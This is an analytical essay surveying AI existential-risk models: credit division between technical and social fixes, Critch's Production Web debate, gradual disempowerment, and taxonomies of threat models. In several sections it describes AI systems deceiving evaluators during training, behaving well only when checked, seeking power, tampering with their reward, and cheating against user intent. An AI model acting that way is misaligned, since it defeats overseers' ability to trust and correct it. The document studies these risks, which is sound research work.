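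Sometimes nobody's behavior passes the test. Suppose two companies are each about to deploy a system with the same dangerous flaw, and either system would cause the catastrophe. If one company becomes cautious, the other's system still causes it, so neither company's haste passes the test. Shah and colleagues make this point about races, writing that if one incautious developer pushes ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". To get a sensible answer, one has to remove the pressure on both companies at once.

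"Removing the technical cause" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the system in the story is aligned, or only that somebody has discovered how to align it. The technical fix prevents the catastrophe under the first meaning but may not under the second. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* points out that people could know how to make an aligned AGI and still die because someone didn't use the method. If the method took an extra six months, a company in a race might skip it. The cheat sheet also describes a social fix without a technical one, in which perfectly coordinated governments could freeze the training of new systems but people still wouldn't know how to build a safe one.

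### Dividing the credit

When the counterfactual test identifies two causes, a standard way to divide the joint result between them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, we consider making the counterfactual changes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each change with the average of what it adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody fixes either the technical problem or the social problem. Fixing only the technical problem lowers the risk to 4 per cent, and fixing only the social problem lowers it to 8 per cent. Fixing both lowers it to 1 per cent, a reduction of 19 percentage points.

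| Order of the fixes | Points removed by the technical fix | Points removed by the social fix |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, then social | 16 | 3 |
| Social, then technical | 7 | 12 |
| Average | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The technical fix gets credit for 11.5 points and the social fix for 7.5. Each does much less when applied second, because they prevent many of the same catastrophes. The reductions each would achieve alone add up to 28 points, which is more than the whole risk.

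The averages divide credit fairly but are a poor guide to what to do next. Once the technical problem is solved, the social fix removes only 3 more points. Suppose instead that either fix alone would remove all of the risk, as might be true of a catastrophe that needs both a misaligned system and a reckless company. Whichever fix comes first removes 20 points and the other removes none, so each averages 10. These equal averages don't show which fix is easier. If one would take two years and the other twenty, a sensible funder would pay for the quicker one.

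Equal shares also arise in the opposite case, where neither fix does anything alone but the two together remove the whole risk. Whichever fix is added last is then credited with all 20 points, so each again averages 10. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but a funder who can afford only one fix would solve the problem in the first and waste the money in the second.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose the social fix consists of a law and an inspectorate to enforce it, and each is useless without the other. The risks are the same as in the table, but there are now three changes and six possible orders. The technical fix removes 16 points in four of those orders and 7 points in the other two, an average of 13. The law and the inspectorate average 3 points each. Counting the social fix as two changes instead of one raises the technical share from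 11.5 to 13.

Any such calculation also assumes that one can fix the technical problem without making the social one worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of misuse. The 4 per cent in the example would have to include the risk of any misuse that successful alignment made possible. If alignment added enough misuse risk, the technical fix alone could raise the total risk. The Shapley calculation would still work, but it would no longer describe two improvements.

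### A six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next AI model shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of cause in practice. Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the delay would last at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion. The delay was a social measure, since the company chose to resist competitive pressure, but its purpose was largely to allow more technical work.

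Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the median in the group's model is only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay applies to one training run, and research continues in the meantime.

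The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Using its model, the group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with high uncertainty about both.

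The 2 to 3 days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer six weeks of extra work will make Anthropic's next model. That added safety was the stated reason for the delay, and nobody outside the company can judge it yet. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had given anything up, since it might just have finished a round of pretraining and been ready to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another reader thought that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception.

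Whether one company's delay affects the overall danger depends on what its rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's September essay, quotes Anthropic's earlier remark that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used this point to defend carrying on. If things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in front and about 60 per cent with anyone else, then stopping alone doubles the chance of disaster, from 20 to 40 per cent. This reasoning is valid, but other companies can use it too. If each of three companies believes that it is the safest, all three will race, and at least two of them are wrong. Sincere concern about safety then has the same effect as greed did in the two-company example.

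Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company can change what the others do. He asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says that after a few such conversations the other firms almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, the counterfactual test should account for rivals' reactions, because a company's restraint could reduce the risk by making restraint easier for everyone. The evidence is his own account of hiring, where copying a rival may require little sacrifice, but copying a six-week delay would require much more.

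Lifland thinks restraint by companies, or even by the United States alone, would not be enough. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is about both technical and social causes. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and the longer that takes, the longer any agreement between rivals must last.

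## Can catastrophe come from systems that are each aligned?

The three locations form a chain for one developer and one system, but a world with advanced AI will contain many such chains. Even if every company's systems follow instructions, the companies may together cause an outcome that none of them wants. If that outcome can be catastrophic, the list of three locations is incomplete.

### The Production Web

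The AI researcher Andrew Critch explored this possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his best-known story, technology companies begin selling software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff. Companies without the software fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it.

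The most automated companies trade mainly with each other. Together they supply materials, construction, electricity and robots that can build almost anything, and they eventually form a self-sufficient "production web". Within a few years, machines replace most of their workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case against the companies because competition law mainly protects consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

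Critch then changes the details, but people still die out in each version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and eventually relax their own. Critch calls the underlying pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

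Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can be at the front choosing the route. Keeping one person away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI system could likewise be harder and less effective than changing the structure of the economy.

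Such a process needs some feedback that keeps it moving in the same direction. In the Production Web, that feedback is competition, which removes slow producers regardless of who they are. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains in a forum comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer, and market features such as monopolies, unions and regulation, matter more here than particular firms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is similar, though Critch thinks they give the feedback little attention in their writing.

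The stories make the concept clear, but they are weak evidence that the process would be robust in reality, because Critch chose how each one ends. A later reviewer of the post pointed out that Critch assumes companies always can and do make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what the efficient ones do.

### What would an aligned chief executive do?

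The longest argument in the comments was about whether the systems in the story are aligned. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought the story showed an ordinary alignment failure, because the management assistants did not serve their users' goals. Paul Christiano agreed, and asked Critch to describe a decision that an aligned automated chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting anyone.

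Christiano accepted that competition would force companies to automate and produce as much as possible, but an aligned company could do the same. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not who benefits. If the machines running a company were all aligned with its shareholders' interests, something other than competition would have to explain why the shareholders end up with nothing.

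He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, since the outcome is a disaster for the company's owners. If oxygen became scarce, he argued, aligned systems should work as hard to secure it as other systems work to secure electricity.

One possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people lose to those that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too weak. He estimated that if the average saver saves 99 per cent of income, someone who saves 95 per cent would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take a small part of such an economy.

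Christiano concluded that the companies' systems must be misaligned because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. The story supports his conclusion, since Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training tuned for productive business practices. The fault is therefore in the specified goal or the trained system.

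Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company they own shares in. An automated chief executive that maximised the share price could therefore harm the owners while fulfilling its formal objective. This problem is an ordinary fault in the specified goal.

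### Fewer and fewer check-ins

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, since research improves alignment without ever guaranteeing it. Small shortfalls can compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

The comparison assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, and Critch explained why this might happen. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, whose comments keep it closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between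 competitors. Critch therefore calls the catastrophe a failure of bargaining.

Christiano considered this a textbook case of misalignment. Alignment research is meant to prevent systems that keep their owners happy day to day while drifting away from what those owners really want. It is also meant to prevent systems that behave well only when somebody can check, knowing that their other actions will lead to their owners' deaths.

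The two were describing different systems. Suppose the AI chief executive foresees that a contract will drain the region's drinking water. If it signs without telling the board because no meeting is scheduled, it is misaligned, since permission to skip routine meetings doesn't cover hiding a disaster. If it warns the board, and the board approves the contract because a rival would otherwise take it, the AI has done its job. Critch's reply includes a warning about skipping meetings but none about the drinking water.

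One reader suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If correcting it took a large share of the work of training it, Christiano's description fits better.

### Who fails to bargain?

Critch also described a way for production to win out over human values even if most people want to preserve them. Two rival cultures both want this, but one of them develops a subculture that cares only about power and efficiency. The subculture makes its host culture more productive, in steps too small to alarm the leaders. The other culture develops a similar subculture to keep up. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other more easily than their host cultures do, because growth is a simpler goal to agree on than human values, and together they overwhelm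 both hosts.

Christiano asked why the subcultures would cooperate so well. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should drive out the generous firms. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that care about their owners can make such deals too, so this doesn't explain why companies that don't would outcompete them.

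Critch says that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members, who are themselves misaligned with humanity's survival. The fault in this version therefore also falls into one of the three categories, the developers' goals, even though competition spreads those goals.

War is a better candidate for a catastrophe outside the three locations. In Critch's "flash war", two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone. A commenter proposed a version without the malfunction, in which leaders on both sides rely on AI advisers that are mostly aligned but bad at military bargaining. Each adviser is trying to do what its own side wants. It recommends firm threats to retaliate and sincerely expects them to keep the peace. The leaders agree, something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves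 too fast for anyone to stop it.

Another participant found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at predicting the result. They argued that an AI powerful enough to get control of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger. The first commenter replied that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other things, and that competition could push them to deploy it before testing it properly. The story is coherent, so a catastrophe without misalignment is possible, but it requires systems that are good enough at other tasks to win people's trust and bad at predicting the results of their decisions.

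The same sceptic doubted that honest advisers would leave the bargaining problem unsolved. The governments of the United States, its allies and China govern a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. If their AIs told them that the present course would kill everyone, them included, they would have strong reasons to agree on limits and enough power to enforce them on companies. The sceptic thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent. Both were personal estimates from 2021, and he gave no calculation for either.

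### What each side would have to show

For the Production Web to be a failure of aligned systems, Critch would need an example with all of these features:

- a particular decision that takes something essential away from people
- an automated chief executive that foresees this and tells its board, which approves
- a cost of refusing so high that companies which refuse lose their influence
- a reason why boards and governments with equally honest advisers can't agree to stop

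His explanation of the check-ins covers part of the second feature. The third feature conflicts, at least over the long run, with Christiano's estimate of how little it takes to look after people. Critch agreed that it would take very little in the long run but thought that a company could gain a decisive advantage early on by ignoring human values.

Christiano would have to show that every route to the same ending includes a system that ignores or hides what its owners would want to know, and that honest warnings, when they come, are usually enough for people to reach an agreement. Finding misaligned systems in Critch's story is not enough, because Critch can accept that they are misaligned and say that nobody fixed them because of competition. The sceptic about war similarly argued that competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems so much freedom.

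Rohin Shah, summarising the exchange for his newsletter, wrote that the story would no longer seem very plausible if either the misalignment or the lack of coordination disappeared or became much less severe. Critch agreed. On that view, fixing either failure would remove most of the risk, and Shapley values would give the two fixes about equal credit. They still disagreed about where another researcher would do more good. Critch favoured work on cooperation, because companies already have reasons to make their systems obey them. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on intent alignment, but thought their interest in the topic mattered more.

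### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument. Large social systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But economies and governments also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them an incentive to serve people even when nobody demands it. If AI can do the work instead, that incentive disappears, and deliberate control weakens too.

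In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and later the people who make decisions. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. In culture, ideas that stopped people from working or staying alive tended not to last, because they harmed the groups that held them. A culture whose books, films and arguments come mostly from AI could keep producing ideas that are bad for people, because it would depend less on people to sustain it. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and a state that gets all of this from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens.

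These changes can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can pay for political influence, the resulting laws can speed up automation, and a culture that admires efficiency can make handing over decisions feel responsible. Kulveit and colleagues think that, as a result, people could permanently lose their influence, and eventually their ability to keep themselves alive.

The drift comes from the incentives of the organisations that use AI systems, so it doesn't require an AI that seeks power. A system that advises a ministry can give good advice by the ministry's standards, and one that runs a factory can run it well. In a later forum discussion, Kulveit said that the argument holds for AIs that do what their developers want and approve of, and that handle conflicts between the things they want reasonably well. He assumes that an institution's AIs will serve the institution's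 interests rather than those of the people who nominally run it.

The three locations don't describe this drift well, because culture shapes what developers want, and so the drift can begin before any of them. Suppose that in thirty years the managers of the subscription company sincerely believe that customers should have no say in anything, and they build an assistant that acts on that belief, as they intended. We would say that the fault lies in the developers' goals, but those managers would be as ordinary for their time as today's managers are for ours, so replacing them would change nothing.

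### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, published one of the most detailed replies, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the most convincing gradual disempowerment scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He considers scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI coherent, but perhaps ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

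His main objection is that people would still own the land, shares and machines. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of income, and owners receive the other 40. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the owners receive all 100. People as a group therefore lose nothing, although those who own little may lose almost all their income. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which films and ideas AIs could sell, and aligned AIs could invest on their behalf.

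Kulveit answered that ownership depends on a state to enforce it. Most people today could survive the loss of their savings because they can work, but someone who lives entirely on investments or tax revenue could not. Owners can also lose control of what they formally own. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors have done since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer has much say in how the state uses it. On culture, Kulveit argued that whoever produces most of it has a large influence on what consumers want to buy.

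A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. If AI followed the same pattern, it would first take some countries by force and the others would then surrender, which is an ordinary takeover. The same reader conceded that writers had persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power, and saw a real danger that AI could persuade people to do the same. The British example therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that power is lost gradually and without a fight.

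Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies could lose control if their AIs told them the truth. They would know what was coming and be few enough to make a deal. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which the AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because nobody can shape the distant future without staying powerful until then. Critch and the sceptic about war likewise disagreed over whether honest advice would produce an agreement, though among company boards rather than heads of state.

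Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and their AIs don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies that sell more truthful ones lose business. People also come to accept AIs spending a growing share of the economy on projects of no value to anyone. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Part of the fault in this scenario lies in the specified goal, since the companies are rewarding what customers like, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

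Davidson doubts that such half-aligned systems would last, because companies would set millions of fast AIs to work on alignment itself. If those AIs were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AIs that seek power. He thinks the concept of gradual disempowerment is most useful in a third case, where companies learn how to make AIs truthful but customers don't want truthful AIs.

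### Would people let it happen?

Davidson expects people to respond as the problem becomes visible. The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a sociological version of this argument in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026). He objects that accounts like Kulveit's contain only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although conflict has accompanied many earlier technologies.

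Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The expectation that AI will make people powerless could produce mass movements, bans or open conflict long before it comes true. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity, and thinks the most serious disruption may come from this reaction as well as from the technology. He adds that the future could branch or reverse in ways that a projection of current trends would miss.

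This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. It also applies to Critch, because a process is robust only if the feedback that keeps it going is stronger than the feedback against it. Jedlička gives reasons to expect resistance but does not estimate how strong it would be. Critch's stories also include some opposition. In the version with adaptable banks, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

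Timing probably matters most. A strike is a serious threat only while companies need workers. If people react when they expect to lose power, as Jedlička predicts, they will still have some to use. But gradual change encourages them to wait until they have lost it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why they would then fail.

### Objectives, information and principals

Kulveit's claim that AIs will serve institutions raises the question of whose interests count. LaCroix makes this question part of the definition of alignment, using a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. In this framework, misalignment has three axes rather than three points along a chain. LaCroix illustrates the axes with software that tells police where to patrol.

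| Axis | What can go wrong | In predictive policing |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The formal objective is a poor stand-in for the real one | The aim is less crime, but the software learns from arrests, which partly measure where police already patrol |
| Information | Principals can't observe, understand or verify what the system does | Residents can't inspect the data or the model |
| Principals | The system serves some people at the expense of others | The software may suit the police department but harm the neighbourhoods it sends patrols to |

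Improving on one of LaCroix's three axes (objectives, information and principals) doesn't guarantee improvement on the others, but the axes interact. In predictive policing, for example, more patrols produce more arrests in the same neighbourhoods, the arrests make those neighbourhoods look more dangerous to the software, and the residents have the least power to correct it. LaCroix roughly matches the objectives axis with outer alignment and the information axis with inner alignment. The principals axis covers the gap between the developer's wishes and the interests of other people, which the usual distinction between outer and inner alignment leaves out.

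LaCroix concludes from this that alignment is a problem of governance. A system can be aligned only with particular principals, and principals disagree, so no system that affects many people can be fully aligned with all of them. Engineers also can't simply measure how misaligned a system is and reduce the number. For a complex social aim, an accurate measure would require a formal statement of the aim, and that statement could itself be used as the objective. Somebody therefore has to decide how much misalignment is acceptable, for whom and with what trade-offs. LaCroix wants institutions to make these decisions openly, with audits, public consultation and ways for people to challenge the results.

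The problem should also grow as systems become more general. LaCroix contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose task is narrow, easy to state, and involves few people with conflicting interests.

LaCroix considers a rival proposal that a system counts as aligned if everyone accepts the procedure for choosing its goals. A fair procedure would help on the principals axis, but people could agree on how to choose a goal and still specify it badly, or fail to notice that the system isn't pursuing it.

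The argument shows that alignment needs governance. It gives less support to LaCroix's stronger claim that the problem is primarily social and political, because an institution can only choose among systems that somebody knows how to build. The principals axis also fits the Production Web poorly. LaCroix is concerned with systems that serve some people at others' expense, whereas in Critch's story the board members die along with everyone else. They all had an interest in surviving but lacked a way to make and enforce an agreement, which is a matter for governance but isn't one of the three axes.

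### Values that nobody programmed

LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values, only objective functions that people program, whereas an employee arrives with values that may conflict with the employer's. Misalignment on the objectives axis therefore comes from the difficulty of writing down what we want.

The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level although only the coin earned reward, is a counterexample. Nobody wrote that goal into the objective function, and stating the objective more carefully would have produced the same function. The failure doesn't fit the information axis well either. LaCroix attributes such failures to the principal's inability to observe or interpret the system's internal state, but the researchers could watch the agent run past the coin repeatedly without changing its behavior. With better information, a sensible developer would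 not deploy such a system, but the lack of information didn't give the system its goal.

LaCroix also writes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for. That was true of the model steering the boat in CoastRunners, but it is doubtful for o3, which could identify in its answers to METR that its plan to cheat went against the user's intention.

LaCroix could reply that "inherent" means present before training. A network with random starting weights has no goals, and whatever it later learns comes from data and methods that people chose. This is correct, but human values also come from genes and upbringing, and we don't say that parents programmed them. The important question for a principal is whether the agent already has tendencies of its own when it starts the job. If the subscription company builds its assistant on another firm's general-purpose model, it is in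 roughly the position of an employer with a new recruit. It didn't choose the model's habits and may not discover them until customers complain.

LaCroix's framework can accommodate learned goals under adverse selection, the economists' term for cases where a principal can't fully assess an agent before hiring it. LaCroix applies the term to models whose inner workings nobody can read. The category makes more sense if models can have learned goals, because the principal could fail to detect them. Accepting learned goals would strengthen LaCroix's case for independent audits. It would also leave more for engineers to do, since replacing a bad goal found by an audit requires a better training method.

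## How published risk models have been sorted

People have made three main attempts to sort the best-known risk models. In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. In 2022, DeepMind's safety team reviewed ten threat models. In 2023, an intern at the French nonprofit EffiSciences found the DeepMind scheme too coarse and compiled *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a shared spreadsheet that anyone can suggest edits to. The three agree about many models. They usually disagree because a model leaves a detail open and each sorter has filled it in differently.

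### The models

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories about a world that uses AI widely. Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, and it is easier to tell whether an adviser has persuaded you than whether it has helped you find out what is true. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people, who leave them to systems that also pursue measurable goals. For example, complaints about the police fall because the police suppress them. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

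In part II, training searches through so many policies that it finds some that seek influence. These score well on almost any training objective, because doing what the overseers want is a good way to gain influence. They behave well until people could no longer recover from many systems failing at once. That point probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Then a few systems stop cooperating, the disruption spreads to others, and people can't get rid of the ones that remain.

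The DeepMind team's *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises most of the other models. Joe Carlsmith argues that people will probably build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power. He thinks such a system will usually seek power if its objective is flawed, because power gives it more options whatever the flaw is. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six claims to estimate about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

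In Ajeya Cotra's model, a company racing its competitors trains a system called Alex on many kinds of tasks, using human feedback and taking only the obvious precautions. Alex comes to understand that it is in training and how its evaluators think. It can then earn more reward by appearing safe and deceiving them when that helps. Alex seizes power when human control weakens.

Evan Hubinger asks how likely training is to produce deceptive alignment. He compares three models that would behave equally well in training, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces. The first has the right values itself, as Jesus did. The second cares about following the right values and studies them, as Martin Luther studied the Bible. The third is like Blaise Pascal, indifferent to the Bible but eager to stay out of Hell. Hubinger thinks the Pascal type is the most likely, partly because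 almost any long-term goal, even a very simple one, gives a model a reason to behave well in training.

Nate Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over at some point to fields as different as physics and psychology, while the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Effective action has a common structure across fields, which training can find, but that structure doesn't determine which goals the abilities serve.

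Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that its goal is to be sent the reward itself. It would then have an incentive to take control of the process that sends the reward.

### Three schemes and their verdicts

Clarke and Martin define an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future, and have goals that people would not want. They separate the scenarios by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Their seven include both parts of *What failure looks like* and Andrew Critch's Production Web. The others are:

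- the "brain in a box", in which a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's
- the "flash economy", a much faster relative of the Production Web
- a later story by Christiano, in which AIs trained to make the world look good end up controlling the sensors
- a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which one of many AIs pulls ahead of the rest

DeepMind's team sorted risk models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both, and any bad feedback in training is enough for the cause to include specification gaming. The path is either a misaligned system seeking power or interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. The team found no risk model in which goal misgeneralization leads to catastrophe through such interactions, and said it would be interesting to see one. It set aside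 risks that come mainly from poor human decisions about how to use AI.

The team attributed five of the ten models to both causes. The feedback rule makes this result more likely because it applies even when only one reward among millions is bad. The team acknowledged this as the rule's main drawback.

The cheat sheet has a column for the developer's goals, headed "intent", and divides social causes into bad actors and coordination failures. It also splits goal misgeneralization into convergent instrumental goals and crystallized proxies. The first, such as gaining resources, are goals that many different systems would develop because they are generally useful. The second are stand-ins that a system happened to learn and keeps pursuing. The author groups the models into three classes: those in which society fails to deal with a problem it could have handled, those in which something about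 intelligence itself makes advanced systems deadly under almost any circumstances, and those in which present trends lead to disaster if nobody acts. The author warns that these classes may be the least accurate part of the sheet, and that the people who wrote the risk models have not agreed to their placements.

| Risk model | Clarke and Martin | DeepMind's team | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
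| Christiano, part I | Outer; slow; many systems | Specification gaming; interacting systems | Society fails |
| Christiano, part II | Inner; slow; many systems | Both causes; power-seeking | Society fails |
| Christiano's later story | Outer; slow; many systems | – | – |
| Production Web | Outer; slow; many systems | Specification gaming; interacting systems | Society fails |
| Flash economy | Outer; fast; many systems | – | Society fails |
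| Brain in a box | Outer or inner; fast; one system | – | – |
| Kokotajlo | Outer or inner; slow; one system | – | – |
| Carlsmith | Cited as elaborating part II | Both causes; power-seeking | Queries an outer reading |
| Cotra | – | Both causes; power-seeking | – |
| Ngo and colleagues | – | Both causes; power-seeking | – |
| Shah | – | Both causes; power-seeking | – |
| Hubinger | – | Goal misgeneralization; power-seeking | Inner |
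| Soares | – | Goal misgeneralization; power-seeking | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | – | Specification gaming; power-seeking | Goal misgeneralization (crystallized proxy) |

A dash means the sorters left the model out or didn't say where it belongs. Ngo and colleagues supplied the model of networks that plan towards their own goals. In Rohin Shah's model, training is a search through programs that finds something close to a planner that picks whatever scores best on some metric. The planner is dangerous if the metric differs from human judgment and more resources always raise the score.

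The "intent" column covers risks that the other two schemes omit. Clarke and two colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about if one occurred. On average, respondents gave a probability of 16 per cent to a brain in a box, 18 per cent to part I, 16 per cent to part II, 26 per cent to war and misuse combined, and the rest to other scenarios. An AI-enabled coup would belong under "intent" in the cheat sheet, but DeepMind's table has no category for it.

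### Models that leave the location open

Each sorter has read Carlsmith's report differently. Clarke and Martin cited it as an elaboration of part II, which they class as inner misalignment. After a reader objected, Carlsmith confirmed that he meant the analysis to cover outer and inner misalignment, one system or many, and fast or slow progress. DeepMind's review places the report under both causes, which fits his intention. The cheat sheet lists the report among its discrepancies with DeepMind, with a question about whether the team takes it to be about outer misalignment. Since the review names both causes, this disagreement may be partly a misreading.

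A risk model can appear under both causes because it needs both or because either is enough. DeepMind's team says that the five models it placed there would still hold if one of the causes were absent, so they are closer to the second kind. In Cotra's model, for example, the evaluators reward some deceptive answers, which is specification gaming. But the final goal of Alex, the AI in the model, might be reward or something else that its inductive bias led it to learn. Either goal gives it a reason to take power. Listing the model under both causes is useful because it shows that a company that perfected its feedback would remove only part of the risk.

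Part II raises a similar question. Clarke and Martin classify it as inner misalignment because the AIs' goals have little to do with the training objective, though they add that it isn't crucial whether that objective was good. DeepMind's team lists both causes. Christiano's text supports leaving the classification open, since he writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a measure breaking down completely and a system that was never pursuing it.

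The DeepMind team also found Soares's model somewhat ambiguous about specification gaming, but classified it under goal misgeneralization because his main argument is that alignment methods fail to carry over. One member later proposed adding a newer model by Soares, in which avoiding deception is hard to separate from limiting an AI's general abilities. This member would probably put it under specification gaming but could see a case for goal misgeneralization.

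### Reward tampering, step by step

The classifications differ most directly on the argument by Cohen and colleagues. DeepMind's team classifies it as specification gaming, while the cheat sheet describes it as more like goal misgeneralization.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and an AI agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn from experience what earns reward.

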